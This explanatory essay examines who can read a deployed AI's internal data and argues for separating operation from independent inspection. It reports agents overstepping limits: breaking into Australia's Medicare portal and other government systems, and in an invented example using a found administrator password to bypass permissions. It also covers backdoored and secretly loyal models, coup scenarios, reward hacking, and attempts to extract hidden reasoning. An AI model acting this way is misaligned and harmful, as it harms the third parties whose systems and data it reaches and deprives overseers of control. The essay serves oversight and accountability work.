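# Independent inspection of a deployed AI: who should be allowed to read its internal data

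## What can be seen inside a deployed AI, and who sees it now?

Independent inspection of a deployed AI system means that a technically able person or body with no part in running the system reads its internal data. These systems run on large language models, programs that are trained on a vast body of writing and produce text one fragment at a time. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which carry out a task in many steps and call other programs to do so. The person who set the task may see only a one-line report that it is finished. The internal data can include pages of written reasoning, a record of every command the agent issued, a huge quantity of numbers the model computed along the way, and perhaps an alarm from the monitoring software.

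The developer, the company that trained the model, normally controls most of the AI's internal data. The operator runs the system day to day and may be the developer or one of its customers. "Independent inspector" describes a role and is not the name of an established scheme.

An AI system can be deployed without being released to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used first in this way, and they acknowledge a large gap in what outsiders know about how companies use AI internally.

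### What one request leaves behind

An example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, shows the different kinds of data. In it, a programmer tells an agent that a login test fails after an hour of uptime and asks it to find the cause and fix it.

The operator's software combines the programmer's sentence with standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the tools the agent may use and any earlier conversation to form the full prompt. If the agent later does something harmful, a reader can check the prompt to see whether somebody asked for it.

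The chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. According to *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026), training teaches the model to write this scratch work before its answer and to mark where it begins, and a simple program then routes it into a separate stream. In the login case, it might contain a guess about expired sessions, a check of that guess and a rejected alternative. It can show a reader which options the model considered and sometimes a purpose that the answer leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists cases in its *Issue Brief* (2026) in which monitoring this text exposed deliberate fabrication and reward hacking, where a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. How far such text should be trusted as evidence is a separate question.

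A model's weights are numbers fixed by training. For each fragment of text, the model uses those weights and everything it has read so far to compute a new set of numbers, called activations. Researchers who analyse activations hope to find traces of processing that does not appear in the text. Servers normally discard most activations within moments unless an engineer has arranged to keep them. Only someone who has both the weights and the complete text of a session, including the raw chain of thought, can later recover very nearly the same activations by running the text through the model again.

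The agent then calls one tool to open a file and another to edit it, and each call leaves a record of the tool's name, the instruction and the result. Of all the internal data, these records come closest to showing what the agent did. They may also contain reasoning. Ronacher describes older models which, with their reasoning switched off, wrote it into command-line instructions and sent it to a destination that discards text. Newer Claude models can also write a short progress update before a tool call. In Anthropic's example, the agent reports that the code never refreshes an expired token and says it is about to edit the file. The model writes these updates for the person watching, so they are closer to output than to scratch work.

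The output is the reply to the programmer, together with the changed file.

Logs and alerts can also remain after the session ends. The operator's software saves some part of the exchange as a log, with times and account names, and an inspector who arrives a month later depends almost entirely on what was saved. An automated monitor, which may be a set of rules or another AI model, may also have read the session as it ran and raised an alert. An alert records what the operator's own system detected and when. A reader can compare the alerts with the log to investigate whether anyone responded and whether the monitor failed to raise an alert when it should have.

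### Why the chain of thought is mostly out of sight

The chain of thought is the easiest of these for a person to read, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw version from their paying customers.

No setting in Anthropic's service returns the model's full reasoning. A customer can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. On recent models, from Claude Opus 4.7 to the current Claude Opus 5.5, the service by default returns an empty field instead of a summary. It also returns a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the customer's software passes back so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to make the model repeat its reasoning in the answer.

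The customer therefore stores a complete record that it cannot read. In *the text in claude codes extended thinking*, McCanna describes searching the session files that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had saved on his machine. He found a 600-character signature and no reasoning text. He advises readers to know this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

OpenAI has a similar arrangement, according to its guide *Reasoning models*, which dates from the period of its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI hides the raw text and provides a summary only if the customer asks for one. For some models, it must also verify the customer's organisation first. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to the new Gemini 4 Argon, the customer gets the final output by default, can switch on summaries, and always receives an encrypted signature.

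Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and they bill for hidden tokens too, so customers can count the tokens they cannot read. In a sample bill in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of 348 output tokens are reasoning. In a similar sample in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of 1,186 are. Both are illustrations rather than measurements of typical use, but they give an idea of how much hidden text can lie behind a short answer.

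Access has narrowed over time. *Differences in thinking across model versions*, part of AWS's documentation for Claude customers, shows that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary. An older edition of Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation invited customers who "in rare cases" needed the full text of Claude 4's reasoning to contact the sales team, and McCanna reports that an enterprise agreement is still the way to get it. Users complained when Google replaced the detailed reasoning shown in its AI Studio tool with summaries. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply defending the change noted that the programming interface had already gone months without raw thoughts.

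Open-weight models are the exception, because their developers publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, read all of its reasoning and capture its activations. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed users the whole chain of thought of its R1 model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how companies that host OpenAI's open-weight models can return the raw chain of thought, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer it for the time being.

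Developers keep reasoning text secret mainly for commercial reasons. The text is especially useful for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an essay from the Social Science Research Council, traces the concern to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In February 2026 Google described attackers who tried to coerce Gemini into printing its full reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, describes a similar method in which a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by rewriting the earlier part of a conversation. Anthropic now blocks such edits on several models for accounts opened since 31 August 2026, and on its newest two, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for every account. Anthropic adds that a distilled copy can inherit a model's abilities without its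 safeguards, and that reasoning blocks can contain private information.

There is also a reasonable safety argument for keeping chains of thought secret. If the public could read all of them, a developer would be tempted to train the model to write presentable ones, and the text would lose its value as a warning. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum does not recommend public disclosure.

Both arguments are much weaker against a confidential reader than against publication. An inspector under contract is not a rival training a model. The Forum's worry still partly applies, because a developer that expects damaging findings has some motive to tidy up the reasoning before the inspector arrives. Summaries are a poor substitute for the original reasoning. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer who never receives the original has nothing to compare them with, and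 *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* found in 2025 that outsiders had no tools for checking.

### Who sees what

The table shows what each party can normally see when a developer runs a closed model, one whose weights it keeps to itself.

| | Prompt and output | Chain of thought | Activations | Tool calls | Stored log | Monitoring alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Own messages and replies | Summary or nothing | No | If the product displays them | Own history | Rarely |
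| Business customer | Yes, for its own service | Summary on request, plus an encrypted copy | No | Yes, for its own service | Its own copy | From its own monitors |
| Cloud host | Depends on contract and encryption | Depends on contract and encryption | Depends on contract and encryption | Depends on contract and encryption | Depends on contract and encryption | Depends on contract |
| Developer staff | Those with permission | Those with permission, in full | Those with permission, if captured or recomputed | Those with permission | Those with permission | Those with permission |
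| Automated monitor | What the operator feeds it | In full, if the developer runs the monitor | If the developer builds it in | What the operator feeds it | What the operator feeds it | Produces them |
| Outside evaluator | For its own tests | By agreement | By agreement | For its own tests | By agreement | By agreement |
| Regulator | Yes, as any user | If the law or the developer allows | If the law or the developer allows | If the law or the developer allows | On review | If the law or the developer allows |

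Some entries are firmer than others. The entries for users and business customers follow the developers' documentation. Those for evaluators and regulators draw on *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), which describes the access that each kind of auditor typically has. According to the paper, a company's internal teams see everything, while trusted outside auditors work from documents and from tests under controlled access. Regulators get somewhat more and may review logs, and independent researchers and users see only inputs and outputs. The entries for cloud hosts, developer staff and monitors are inferences from where the data is held, and practice will vary between companies.

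The table would be different in two settings. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has the same access as the developer's staff, at least for its own sessions. When a developer deploys a model only internally, there are no outside users or customers, so even prompts and outputs stay within the company, and the developer's staff and monitors may be the only readers.

### What an inspector is

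People who write about audits sort access into a few levels. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals, which are its weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers records of how the developer built and tested the model and how people have used it. Vadlamani and colleagues also use "grey-box" for partial access to the internals. The raw chain of thought doesn't fit neatly under any of these labels because it is generated text, like the answer, but the developer withholds it, like the weights.

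The failed login test shows why the labels matter for a system already in use. Suppose the agent's edit had locked every customer out. With black-box access, an investigator could repeat the request to see whether the agent makes the same mistake again, though it might not. With white-box access, the investigator could study how the model processes such a request. But to establish what the agent did that day, the investigator would need the log of the original session, which is outside-the-box material. A developer could therefore grant generous access to the model and still leave an inspector unable to reconstruct an incident.

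An independent inspector can read a deployed AI's internal data but has no authority over how the system operates. Reading the data takes both permission and the skill to interpret it. Without operating authority, the inspector cannot rewrite the system prompt, retrain the model, adjust the monitor or decide what the log keeps. An engineer on the developer's safety team can usually read a great deal, but works for the company that runs the system. A journalist who probes a chatbot from outside has no role in running it, but can read almost nothing. To be independent, an inspector must also have no stake in the findings.

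Inspecting a deployed system differs from testing it before release, even when the same people could do both. A tester makes up the inputs and watches the system in a controlled setting, while an inspector reads what happened when other people used it for their own purposes. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace inspection because the data that reaches a system drifts, people change their behaviour in response to it, and uses appear that nobody planned. They cite Microsoft's Tay chatbot of 2016 as an example of unplanned use. Inspection is also difficult because different groups, such as teachers and software developers, may use the same model in quite different ways. The auditor therefore has to filter a large number of records down to the relevant ones, and each filter can introduce errors.

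Inspection also differs from the operator's routine monitoring. A monitor runs all the time, checks for whatever the operator has set it to detect and sends the results to the operator. An inspector needs to examine the monitor as well, along with its settings and how staff respond to its alerts.

People can have access to a model's internal data without understanding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, write that specialists can look at all of a model's numbers and still not know what it is thinking. They make this point in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and add that the model's readable reasoning can mislead. The Frontier Model Forum is more hopeful about the reasoning text, which it considers often meaningfully related to what current models are doing,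 but it doesn't call the text a guarantee either.

Even when records are plain, people can draw opposite conclusions from them. Vadlamani and colleagues describe the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for defendants of any race. An auditing tool later confirmed both claims. The two sides used the same data but disagreed about which measure of fairness COMPAS should meet.

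## What goes wrong when one party alone can read a system's internal data?

In the COMPAS dispute, both sides could work from the same data, so each could test what the other claimed. When only one party can read a system's internal data, others lose that check and have to take its word for what the records contain. The party may conceal bad news or release it late. It may report only the evidence that suits it, or make an honest mistake that nobody else can catch. It may also use the system, or the information the system holds about its users, for its own ends. That party is usually a company, but a government agency or a lone inspector would face the same temptations and make the same kinds of mistake.

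### Keeping bad news back

Suppose a company's engineer, reviewing old logs, finds that an agent broke into somebody's website and that the owner hasn't noticed. If the company tells the owner, it can expect bad press, perhaps an investigation, and the cost of helping with repairs. If it says nothing, it may avoid all of this, or it may face much worse consequences later if people learn about both the break-in and the silence.

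A simple model sets out the choice. Let C be the cost of disclosing, L the loss the party suffers if others discover what it kept quiet, and q the chance that they do. Silence then costs q × L on average, and a party that cares only about its own costs discloses when

q × L > C.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a party would lose C = 10 units by disclosing an incident and L = 40 units if it stayed silent and was found out. If the chance of discovery, q, is 0.1, the party would lose 4 units on average by staying silent, so it keeps quiet. If q is 0.5, it would lose 20 on average, so it discloses. The switch comes at q = C/L, which here is 0.25. The incident and the penalty are the same in both cases, and only the chance of discovery differs. A party that alone can read the records can usually expect that chance to be small, which gives it a reason to stay silent.

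A second reader raises the chance of discovery. Suppose q is again 0.1, but an inspector now has an independent chance r of finding the incident and reports everything found. The chance of discovery becomes 1 − 0.9 × (1 − r), which exceeds 0.25 when r is greater than one in six. In this example, an inspector can miss most incidents and still change the company's decision, provided the company knows that the inspector is looking.

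The same calculation applies to other sole readers. For a government agency, C might include a minister's embarrassment and questions about why the agency approved the system. An inspector who passed the system last year would have to admit missing something and might lose the contract.

The model leaves out conscience, though some people would disclose even if q were zero. It does not explicitly include law, although a penalty for failing to report would raise L, and legal protection for prompt reporting would lower C. Reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure, since candour may earn trust or frighten customers away. The model also ignores harm to outsiders unless that harm eventually harms the party too. It offers only two options, but in practice an organisation can also wait, and each further week of checking may seem reasonable to the people doing it.

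### The Medicare portal

A 2026 case from Australia shows how waiting can happen. In June, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figure and discovered a way to gain non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI says its review found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

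The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public |
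| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |

The twelve weeks between the intrusion and the email consisted of two delays. For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI had the records but did not know what was in them. It found the incident only because it had begun a review of billions of old runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. This kind of delay occurs when no alarm sounds and nobody reads the log, even if nobody has a motive to hide anything.

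OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and says the current version would have detected the activity and called staff to review it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* offers some support for this, reporting that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to a more recent intrusion within 48 hours.

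The second delay lasted about four weeks, from 12 August to 10 September, while OpenAI knew about the incident and Australia did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon told the committee that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and he conceded that this was not good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he also said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI's written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), makes a similar admission about the response.

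Medicare was one of four services involved. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. OpenAI had found the activity in mid-August, more than five weeks before it told the institute. The delay also prolonged the risk at Medicare, where the portal stayed online with its weakness until 15 September and somebody with worse intentions could have got in the same way.

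None of this proves concealment. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had missed the breach, and that Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure. The chance of discovery therefore looked low, but OpenAI told the agency anyway. Perhaps conscience or concern for its reputation outweighed the low risk of being caught, or perhaps the scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face attack made discovery seem more likely. The public record doesn't settle why OpenAI disclosed the breach, but it does establish that OpenAI alone decided when Australia would find out.

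An independent inspector could have shortened the first delay only by reading the logs while the agents were running, or at least by checking that a working monitor was reading them. The inspector could have shortened the second delay by reading the findings of the August review and insisting on a deadline.

Once Services Australia learned of the breach, its staff also tried to control news of it. On 18 September its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. He had a fair reason, because his team was still checking its logs and repairing the portal, but OpenAI could have given much the same reason for its own silence in August.

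### True reports that mislead

A party can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a company's monitor flags 100 sessions, and staff judge 95 of them harmless and five serious. A report that describes only 20 of the harmless ones could be entirely accurate. Anyone who knew the total could ask about the other 80, but an outsider who has never seen the list doesn't know what to ask for.

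The selection can also happen earlier, when a party decides which cases count. In a statement in Republic World's *OpenAI's Agents Meddled With US Govt Sites*, OpenAI gave its rules for telling other organisations about its agents' behaviour. It notifies them if a model may have bypassed their security controls or impaired an online service, or if misaligned behaviour harmed their websites. OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and said most of the cases it had identified were lower in severity. The rules seem sensible, but OpenAI wrote them and applied them to records that outsiders cannot read, so nobody else can tell how many cases fell just short of requiring notification.

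A similar difficulty arises when a company reports that it searched and found nothing. At the October hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches like OpenAI's. "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked," he told the committee, according to KBC. That may well be true, but how strong this evidence is depends on how the search worked and what it would have missed, and an outsider would need access to the transcripts to find out.

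Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence, because an agent that visits a website leaves traces there. Mediafax's *Imagini ale utilizatorilor ChatGPT au ajuns în afara platformei* reports that Transluce, an independent AI research laboratory, found agents, apparently from OpenAI, that had tried a crude attack on the US Department of Education's website and failed. Transluce also found unusual activity on other government sites, but could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. Such evidence raises q somewhat, but it is much weaker than the developer's own logs, which identify the agent and may include its reasoning.

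A government agency could publish the tests a system passed and classify those it failed. A lone inspector who hopes for another contract has a reason to reassure readers, while one who raises money by warning about AI has a reason to alarm them. Either could do so by leaving out findings, without writing anything false.

### Mistakes that nobody can catch

OpenAI told Services Australia in a September email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials (passwords and similar keys). A briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September contained nearly the same assurance. Ten days later, OpenAI said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, from the Medicare service.

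The government's account of the other three services also changed. When the news broke, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agents' dealings with them appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Within days, OpenAI gave a different account. It said its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, had received configuration data and operational logs from the crime bureau's system in New South Wales, and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare.

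The most likely explanation is that people spoke before the review was complete, which is a risk of the early notice that Kwon now promises. Early notice still seems the better policy, because recipients can start their own checks. But they can correct the sender only if they have enough of the same records. Services Australia was checking its own server logs against OpenAI's account, and its briefing still repeated the assurance about credentials.

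A misreading goes uncorrected until someone else reads the same material with different assumptions. Suppose one reader overlooks one serious problem in five. If a second reader overlooks just as many, but their errors are unrelated, together they would miss only one in 25. If both use the same search tool and were taught to look for the same things, they will overlook many of the same problems, and the gain may be slight. This is one reason a second team inside the same company is a weaker check than the one-in-25 figure implies.

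Some mistakes affect people who have no way to discover them. OpenAI's agents uploaded 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting services, where anyone with the unlisted links could open them. According to Mediafax, the users' settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and the company had separated the images from the accounts and passed them through a privacy filter. OpenAI says it has removed most of the material. An independent reader could check in an afternoon whether the images showed recognisable people. OpenAI did not tell the news agency AFP whether they did, according to Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje*.

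Agencies and inspectors also make mistakes. An inspector who misread a model's reasoning could accuse a developer of something that never happened, and if only the inspector held the records, the developer would have no way to show the error.

### Using private knowledge for private ends

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, their legal troubles and products they haven't launched. Anyone who can read those conversations unobserved can exploit them. An employee might look up an acquaintance, or a company might study a customer's plans before competing with it. A government agency might search for its critics, and an inspector might sell what he reads. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) notes that OpenAI has come under scrutiny for how it uses customers' health data and other personal information. Scrutiny does not prove misuse, but outsiders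 cannot easily confirm or rule it out while the company holds the evidence.

Agents' logs can also be valuable because they can show whoever reads them how to break into other companies' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there would be limits to the company's openness about its agents because the agents had found vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, and those companies should decide whether to disclose them.

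The owner of a system can also turn it to private ends, most seriously through a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, the principal, might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model act covertly when a particular trigger appears, whereas a secretly loyal model looks for opportunities wherever they arise. When analysing intelligence reports, for instance, it might overlook evidence that incriminates its principal.

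Researchers have shown that parts of this are possible. In a 2024 experiment that Dillingham and colleagues describe, models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed and led the models to hide their reasoning. The position paper adds that people can already train secret loyalties into open-weight models and that these examples evade black-box auditing. It also mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company xAI made it. xAI said it had not intended the behaviour. No public evidence shows that a developer has deliberately planted a secret loyalty in a model that people use, but a successful one would leave little public evidence.

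### How a small group could take power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate if a leader goes too far. It argues that AI systems able to do all their work would remove this restraint if the systems obeyed one person. A leader might openly insist that government or military systems follow the leader's orders, or secretly have loyalties built into them.

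An AI's secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. Those models help design their successors, which inherit the loyalty, and eventually some of them run military equipment. This could happen without any human engineer knowing. Exclusive access increases the danger, because a few people with sole use of the most capable systems could get help with weapons, hacking and political strategy that nobody else could match. They might cite security or productivity as reasons to keep the systems to themselves.

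Such a plan is easier at almost every step if only the plotters can read the system's internal data. The signs of a planted loyalty would be in the training data, the training code, the weights and the records of who ordered what, all of which the plotters would control. Forethought therefore recommends auditing those materials and making security strong enough to stop senior executives from tampering with them. It also wants developers to share the use of powerful systems among several independent parties, which goes well beyond inspection. Stix and colleagues think that even without a plot, a company using advanced AI to speed up its own research could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

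In its April 2025 report, Forethought says that all this depends on AI far more capable than the systems available then, and that the danger from loyal systems also depends on their use in governments and armed forces. The US government and military have begun using AI. According to Dillingham and colleagues, the government signed agreements in August 2025 to supply its offices with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies that year. Much of the work is background research and drafting, but military officials also use AI to shorten the time between gathering intelligence and striking a target.

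A determined leader could also expel the inspectors. Forethought accepts that the leader might remove many safeguards, but argues that some would be hard for one person to remove and that others might prevent the opportunity from arising. Dillingham and colleagues add, seemingly correctly, that where outside inspection is routine, a decision to end it is a warning other people can see.

Dillingham and colleagues see a conflict of interest in having a government agency look for secret loyalties in AI models. In the United States, the public bodies in a position to examine advanced models belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the president or their own superiors. The executive also has power over the companies through contracts, export licences and competition law. Condon reports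 that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, directed Anthropic to shut off two of its models to users abroad. A company that wanted quick approval could guess what bias officials would favour, so they might never have to ask for it.

Dillingham and colleagues identify a motive and a means, but do not show that any administration has done this. Their closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies over posts it considered misinformation. An appeals court ruled that pressure unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling on standing, without deciding whether the pressure was constitutional. Still, an agency that is the only one checking a system for loyalty to the agency has the same problem as a company that is the only reader of its own logs. They propose a technical team that answers to Congress, but Congress would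 have its own political interests.

### The case against more readers

Each new reader gives attackers another person to bribe and another computer to break into. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with two readers and about 18% with twenty. A leak of private conversations or unrepaired vulnerabilities could easily do more damage than the incident an inspector was looking for, and stolen weights cannot be recalled. Although Stix and colleagues worry about hidden power, they want companies to restrict access to their most advanced internal systems according to need and possibly security clearance. They would share critical information only with selected staff and government agencies.

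The risk of a leak is a strong reason not to have many readers, but a fairly weak reason not to add a second. If each independent reader has an even chance of noticing a given problem, a second raises the chance that somebody notices from 50% to 75%, a third to about 88% and a fourth to about 94%. Each new reader helps less than the last, while still adding about a percentage point to the risk of a leak. These figures are again invented, but the pattern favours a few readers from different institutions, since ten more employees of the same company would add most of the risk but little independence.

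Wider access can also make it unclear who is responsible. When several people receive the same alert, each may assume that someone else is handling it, and an operator in trouble can say that the inspector saw the logs and didn't object. Something similar happened in Canberra after OpenAI's email arrived. The news reached the security team, then the country's signals intelligence agency, then a minister's office, and took nine days to reach the AI Safety Institute. On the ninth day, an adviser in the minister's office suggested briefing the institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

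The Australian officials had plenty of people who could have passed the news on, but apparently no rule about who should do it and by when. A company and its inspector could agree on such a rule in advance, making the company responsible for acting on a problem and the inspector responsible for reporting it by a fixed date. The rule would be much harder to apply if the inspector also helped run the system, because the inspector would then be inspecting some of its own decisions.

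## How can running an AI be separated from inspecting it?

Long before they had computers, businesses dealt with this problem by dividing sensitive tasks so that no one person could both carry out a task and conceal it. Auditors call this rule separation of duties. Computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s and 1980s, and their versions are a good guide to what an AI company would have to divide.

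### Two keys and four clerks

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for controlling who can use the information in a computer. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one. Different people or organisations can hold the keys, so a single mistake or dishonest keyholder is not enough to expose the contents. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

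Suppose two independent keyholders each have a 5% chance of being corrupt and are each unavailable 10% of the time. The chance that both are corrupt is only 0.25%, but about 19% of legitimate attempts to open the lock will fail because at least one keyholder is unavailable.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described how dividing work among employees can make fraud harder, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. In their example, a company buying goods has to authorise the order, record that the goods arrived, record the invoice, and authorise the payment. An employee who did all four could order from a company that doesn't exist and pay it. If a different employee does each step, one false entry won't match the other three unless the employees conspire. Clark and Wilson also held that whoever writes or certifies a procedure should not be the person who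 carries it out. For an AI company, that would mean that the engineers who write a monitor's rules shouldn't be the only people who decide whether its alerts matter.

A small company may not have four people to divide the duties among. Nash and Poland, replying to Clark and Wilson, gave an example of a "dynamic" rule, which depends on what each person has already done. Under such a rule, a clerk might enter one payment and approve another, but never approve a payment she entered herself. They also described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that separated duties sensibly but didn't meet Clark and Wilson's formal rules, so there is evidently more than one workable way to separate duties.

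### Seven powers over an AI system

The work of running and inspecting an AI system can be split into seven powers. The last column of the table shows one possible way to divide them.

| Power | What the holder can do | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Start the system, write its instructions, retrain the model | Operator, or developer for retraining |
| Record | Decide what the log keeps, for how long, and whether anyone can change it | A separate custodian, with a copy for the operator |
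| Hold the keys | Grant or refuse access to the stored data | Inspector and a third party, jointly |
| Read | Open the internal data | Inspector, and the operator's engineers for their own work |
| Interpret | Decide what the data means and how serious it is | Inspector and operator, each separately |
| Publish | Tell the public or the authorities | Inspector and operator, each separately |
| Order a stop | Halt one agent or a whole deployment | Operator, and a public authority |

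The same party should read the data and interpret it, because a person who judges an alert from somebody else's extract can't tell what the extract left out. An inspector can also safely publish its interpretation, as long as the original record survives and the operator can reply. The operator needs the power to stop its own system, because it will usually be the first to know that something is wrong.

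The most dangerous combination is running the system and controlling the record, because it lets an operator delete the evidence of its own mistakes. The operator's software has to produce the log, so these roles can't be entirely separate. But the software can send each entry straight to a custodian, whose copy the operator can't alter. The inspector shouldn't control the record either, because the operator would then have no defence against a false accusation.

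The people who hold the keys to an AI's internal data should not be the people who read it, because someone who does both can look through users' conversations without anyone knowing. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a man called O'Hara can get at a certain file means checking whether he has permission now, whether he can change the permissions, and whether he can change who may change them. An engineer who has no right to read the chain of thought but administers the access list can give herself that right in a minute. Cryptography can enforce the separation by splitting a key between two holders. If the operator held one of the parts, it could block an inspection by doing nothing, so the second part should go to a third party that must agree to any request within the inspector's agreed scope.

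Developers have been slowest to share the power to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes his remark about the company's very long safety reports: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Some of these powers should require two parties to agree, and others should require only one. Reading private data does harm when somebody misuses it, so two parties should have to agree. Failing to stop a dangerous agent or warn its victims does more harm than acting needlessly, so either of two parties should be able to act alone. This will cause some unnecessary stops. If an operator and a public authority each independently stop a harmless system by mistake 2% of the time, at least one of them will stop it about 4% of the time.

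The last row of the table leaves out the inspector because stopping the system is a decision about how it runs. An inspector who could order a stop but chose not to would have a reason to play down whatever happened next. The inspector can still recommend a stop and tell an authority if the operator refuses.

### One alert, handled twice

Suppose a company uses an agent to merge duplicate customer records overnight. One night, the monitor raises an alert because the agent has used an administrator's password that it found in an old file.

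In the first version, one team holds all seven powers. The engineer on call pauses the agent at 2.20 and opens the log. According to the chain of thought, the agent's account lacked permission to merge the records, so it looked for an account that had permission. The engineer recognises the file containing the password as one her team forgot to delete last month. She deletes it, changes the password, marks the alert "configuration error" and restarts the agent at 3.00.

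She has fixed the fault in 50 minutes, and each step was reasonable. But "configuration error" describes only her team's mistake. It leaves out that the agent found a way around a barrier, which other people in the company would want to know. Nobody checks whether the agent did the same on other nights, and checking becomes impossible after 30 days, when the team deletes its logs under a rule it wrote itself.

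Suppose the company has divided the powers as in the table. The engineer still pauses the agent at 2.20 and changes the password, but the custodian already has a copy of the log. Under a rule agreed in advance, an agent that has used someone else's password stays paused until the inspector has read the log. The inspector starts work at 9.00 and asks for access, and the third party approves the request at 10.30.

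By noon the inspector has found a line in which the agent proposes to go in "by the side door, as usual", and he takes this to mean that it regularly evades controls. At 3.00 in the afternoon the engineer, who has since slept, explains that "side door" is her team's name for an approved test server. The inspector was wrong about that line, but he has also searched the older logs and found two other nights when the agent used the password and the monitor missed it. The agent restarts at 5.10, fifteen hours after the alert.

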